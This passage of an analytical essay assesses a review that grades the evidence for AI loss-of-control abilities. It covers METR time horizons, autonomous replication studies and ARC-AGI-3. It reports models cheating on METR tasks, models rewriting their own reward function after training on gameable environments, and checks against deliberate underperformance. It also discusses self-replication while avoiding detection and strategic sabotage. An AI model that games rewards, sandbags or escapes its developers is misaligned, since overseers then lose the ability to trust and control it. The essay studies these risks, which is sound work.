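Sol's lower figure comes from counting the runs in which it cheated as failures, and the higher one from counting them as successes. METR (2026) warned, in a report that OpenAI had to approve, that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated these runs. Astra's figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues' November update, which added much longer tasks. Faisal gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months from 2019 to 2025.

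The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. METR's January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

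The fitted curve can also be misleading. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of those that take two to four hours. The failures on the longer tasks pulled the curve down and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. Because the curve has only two parameters, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very long tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limits.

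Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem of construct validity, because equal proportional increases in time horizon need not reflect equal gains in ability.

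### Why the two METR studies got different labels

METR's original time-horizon study received a rating of "caution" for content, construct and external validity, so its label is "weakly plausible". METR's later comparison of time horizons across domains received "caution" for content and external validity but "insufficient" for construct validity, so its label is "speculative".

The difference in labels was small and depended on one rater's judgement. On construct validity, that rater graded the two METR studies differently, while another marked both insufficient and the third marked both caution.

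Uuk and colleagues say the original study is stronger because it includes multiple domains. This is odd, since METR did the later study to compare domains. A better reason for the later study's low grade would be that it covers mathematics and science questions, and answering these involves little independent action.

The third study, by Lynch and colleagues, received a grade of "reasonable" for construct validity because the models acted as agents in settings that resembled real deployment. But it received "caution" on the other two criteria, so its label is no higher than that of METR's original study.

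### From programming to dangerous work

Uuk and colleagues' main reservation about agency is that success in one domain doesn't show that a model would succeed in a very different, dangerous one. They accept that working independently on many ordinary tasks could be a step towards dangerous abilities, but none of the three studies tested whether it is.

METR's own findings support this caution. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had improved to what METR calls "borderline above the bar". OpenAI found that its models did worse on real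 tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

However, METR's tasks are closer to some kinds of dangerous work than to others, and a single grade for "agency" does not show this. Uuk and colleagues list research and development, weapons engineering and social manipulation together. METR's tasks already include machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide much more direct evidence about automated AI research or hacking than about manipulation.

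In one study in the review, behaviour did generalise to something more worrying. Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game, and some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases and under artificial conditions, but it shows that such generalisation is possible. However, the study was about reward hacking, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence on agency.

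METR has also used time horizons to argue that a model is not dangerous. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three threats METR assessed: automated AI research, autonomous replication, and strategic sabotage. METR concluded that GPT-5 didn't pose catastrophic risks from any of them.

This reasoning needs less generalisation. If a model fails at most day-long software tasks, which are close to what developers train it for, it is unlikely to manage weeks of harder work while hiding from its developer. METR also didn't rely on the time horizon alone. Its *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and that OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. But the argument weakens as time horizons lengthen, and it no longer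 applies in this form once they reach a working week.

### Two studies of autonomous replication

The review includes two 2025 studies of autonomous replication that reach opposite conclusions. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems had replicated themselves without human help. Black and colleagues built RepliBench, which tests the separate skills that replication requires, and found that models fell short of the level needed.

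Both studies received "reasonable" for construct validity and "caution" for the other two criteria. One study therefore makes the property weakly plausible and the other makes it weakly implausible, so the rules label it "speculative". Two fairly careful studies that disagree can lead to the same label as a set of bad studies.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Uuk and colleagues describe them as complementary, since one tests many single tasks and the other tests a few integrated scenarios. A system could copy itself under favourable conditions, as Pan and colleagues found, but lack other skills it would need to keep running elsewhere. Neither study showed a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of tasks, such as obtaining resources, avoiding detection and acquiring more computing power.

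A model's chance of completing a whole task is hard to estimate from tests of separate skills. Suppose that replication takes ten steps and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. It completes all ten 11% of the time with one try per step, and 92% of the time with three independent tries per step. Whether defenders notice the failed tries matters most here, and neither study tested that under realistic conditions.

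A missing skill doesn't always prevent a model from completing a task. Jo and Wilson describe one account of ability in which a task requires every skill on a list, and another in which any one of the skills is enough. Replication probably combines the two. An AI model needs a machine to run on, but if it can't rent a server, it might be able to break into one.

There is also a reason to give the positive study more weight. The review's claims are about near-future AI, and a failure by a model from early 2025 is poor evidence about its successors, whereas a success is better evidence because later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones. By that argument, "weakly plausible", the lenient raters' label, describes autonomous replication better than "speculative". The same correction applies to situational awareness, where the negative studies also tested older models.

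### The same questions applied to ARC-AGI-3

Uuk and colleagues did not grade ARC-AGI-3, and their selection rules favoured studies that explicitly discuss loss of control. But the questions are public, so anyone can apply them. The grades below are an illustration and have no standing as a finding. They all concern GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on the unfamiliar games, and only the claim changes:

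| Claim about Astra | Construct | Content | External | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adapts to new games of this kind | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly plausible |
| It can find its way around unfamiliar software | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| It can act autonomously in the world | Caution | Insufficient | Insufficient | Speculative |

The benchmark supports the claim about new games well because ARC Prize designed the hidden games to test it. Its external validity calls for caution because Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

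The claim about unfamiliar software is further from the test, because real software can have hidden effects and changing rules.

The test leaves out too much to measure autonomy in the world. The games don't require a model to obtain money or computers, deal with people who are trying to stop it, or keep going with no definite end. The conditions also differ fundamentally from real use.

A small change in judgement could also change these labels. A stricter rater might lower the first claim's construct grade to "caution" because nobody has ruled out heavy practice on similar games. The claim would then be labelled "weakly plausible".

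The conclusion depends on the date of the rating as much as on the rater. A few months before Astra, the same grades applied to GPT-5.5's near-zero score would have made "adapts to new games" highly implausible. A rater who knew about the harness's memory problem could have marked external validity insufficient and made the claim speculative, which would have described the evidence better.

### How far to trust the labels

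Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so the review covers models available by the middle of that year. They describe these models as one generation behind the frontier, which seems to understate the gap, because the longest time horizons have since grown from a few hours to about a working week. The review is still useful for judging the quality of the tests, but it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

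The review also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. It argues that this makes its cautious conclusion safer, because even a selection tilted towards alarming findings produced nothing stronger than "weakly plausible". This is partly right, since the selection probably inflates the number of positive findings. But the labels also depend on the studies' quality, and influential studies aren't necessarily rigorous, so a wider search might have found less famous studies with better grades.

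Grading is subjective, as the grades for the METR studies show. Pairs of raters gave the same grade about 73% of the time, but 79% of all grades were "caution", so raters would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24. Another statistic, designed for lopsided grades like these, was 0.67. The raters had also seen AI models' lists of possible flaws in the studies, so their grades weren't fully independent.

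It may never be responsible to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The review's rules allow a study to be rated highly plausible without a reasonable grade for external validity, but only if it gets reasonable grades on both of the other criteria. Only one of the 25 assessments met this condition, and it found evidence *against* situational awareness. A regulator who waits for the strongest rating may therefore not act until after the harm has happened.

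### Whether weak evidence is enough to act on

Uuk and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to delay action against irreversible harm. They argue that weak evidence about a possible catastrophe calls for better evidence, through independent testing, incident reporting and more realistic experiments. They also warn regulators against neglecting risks that have stronger support.

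One objection is that a society can't take precautions against everything it can imagine. The labels are meant to help by separating dangers that have some support from those that have none. But they don't include probabilities, so they can't determine how much to spend on precautions. Two risks could both be labelled weakly plausible when one has a 10% chance and the other a 0.01% chance.

The case for precaution is therefore stronger for some measures than for others. Better testing is a small burden compared with an irreversible loss of control, and tests of replication and persuasion also help against deliberate misuse, so it is worth doing even if the probability of losing control is low. Stopping the development of a model is a much larger burden, and a claim that is only "weakly plausible" isn't enough to justify it. A company or regulator considering that step would need an estimate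 of the probability, or direct evidence about the model.

Waiting for incidents after release is not a safe way to get that evidence. Uuk and colleagues point out that in the most severe cases, people might be unable to detect the incident, trace it to a model or reverse it.
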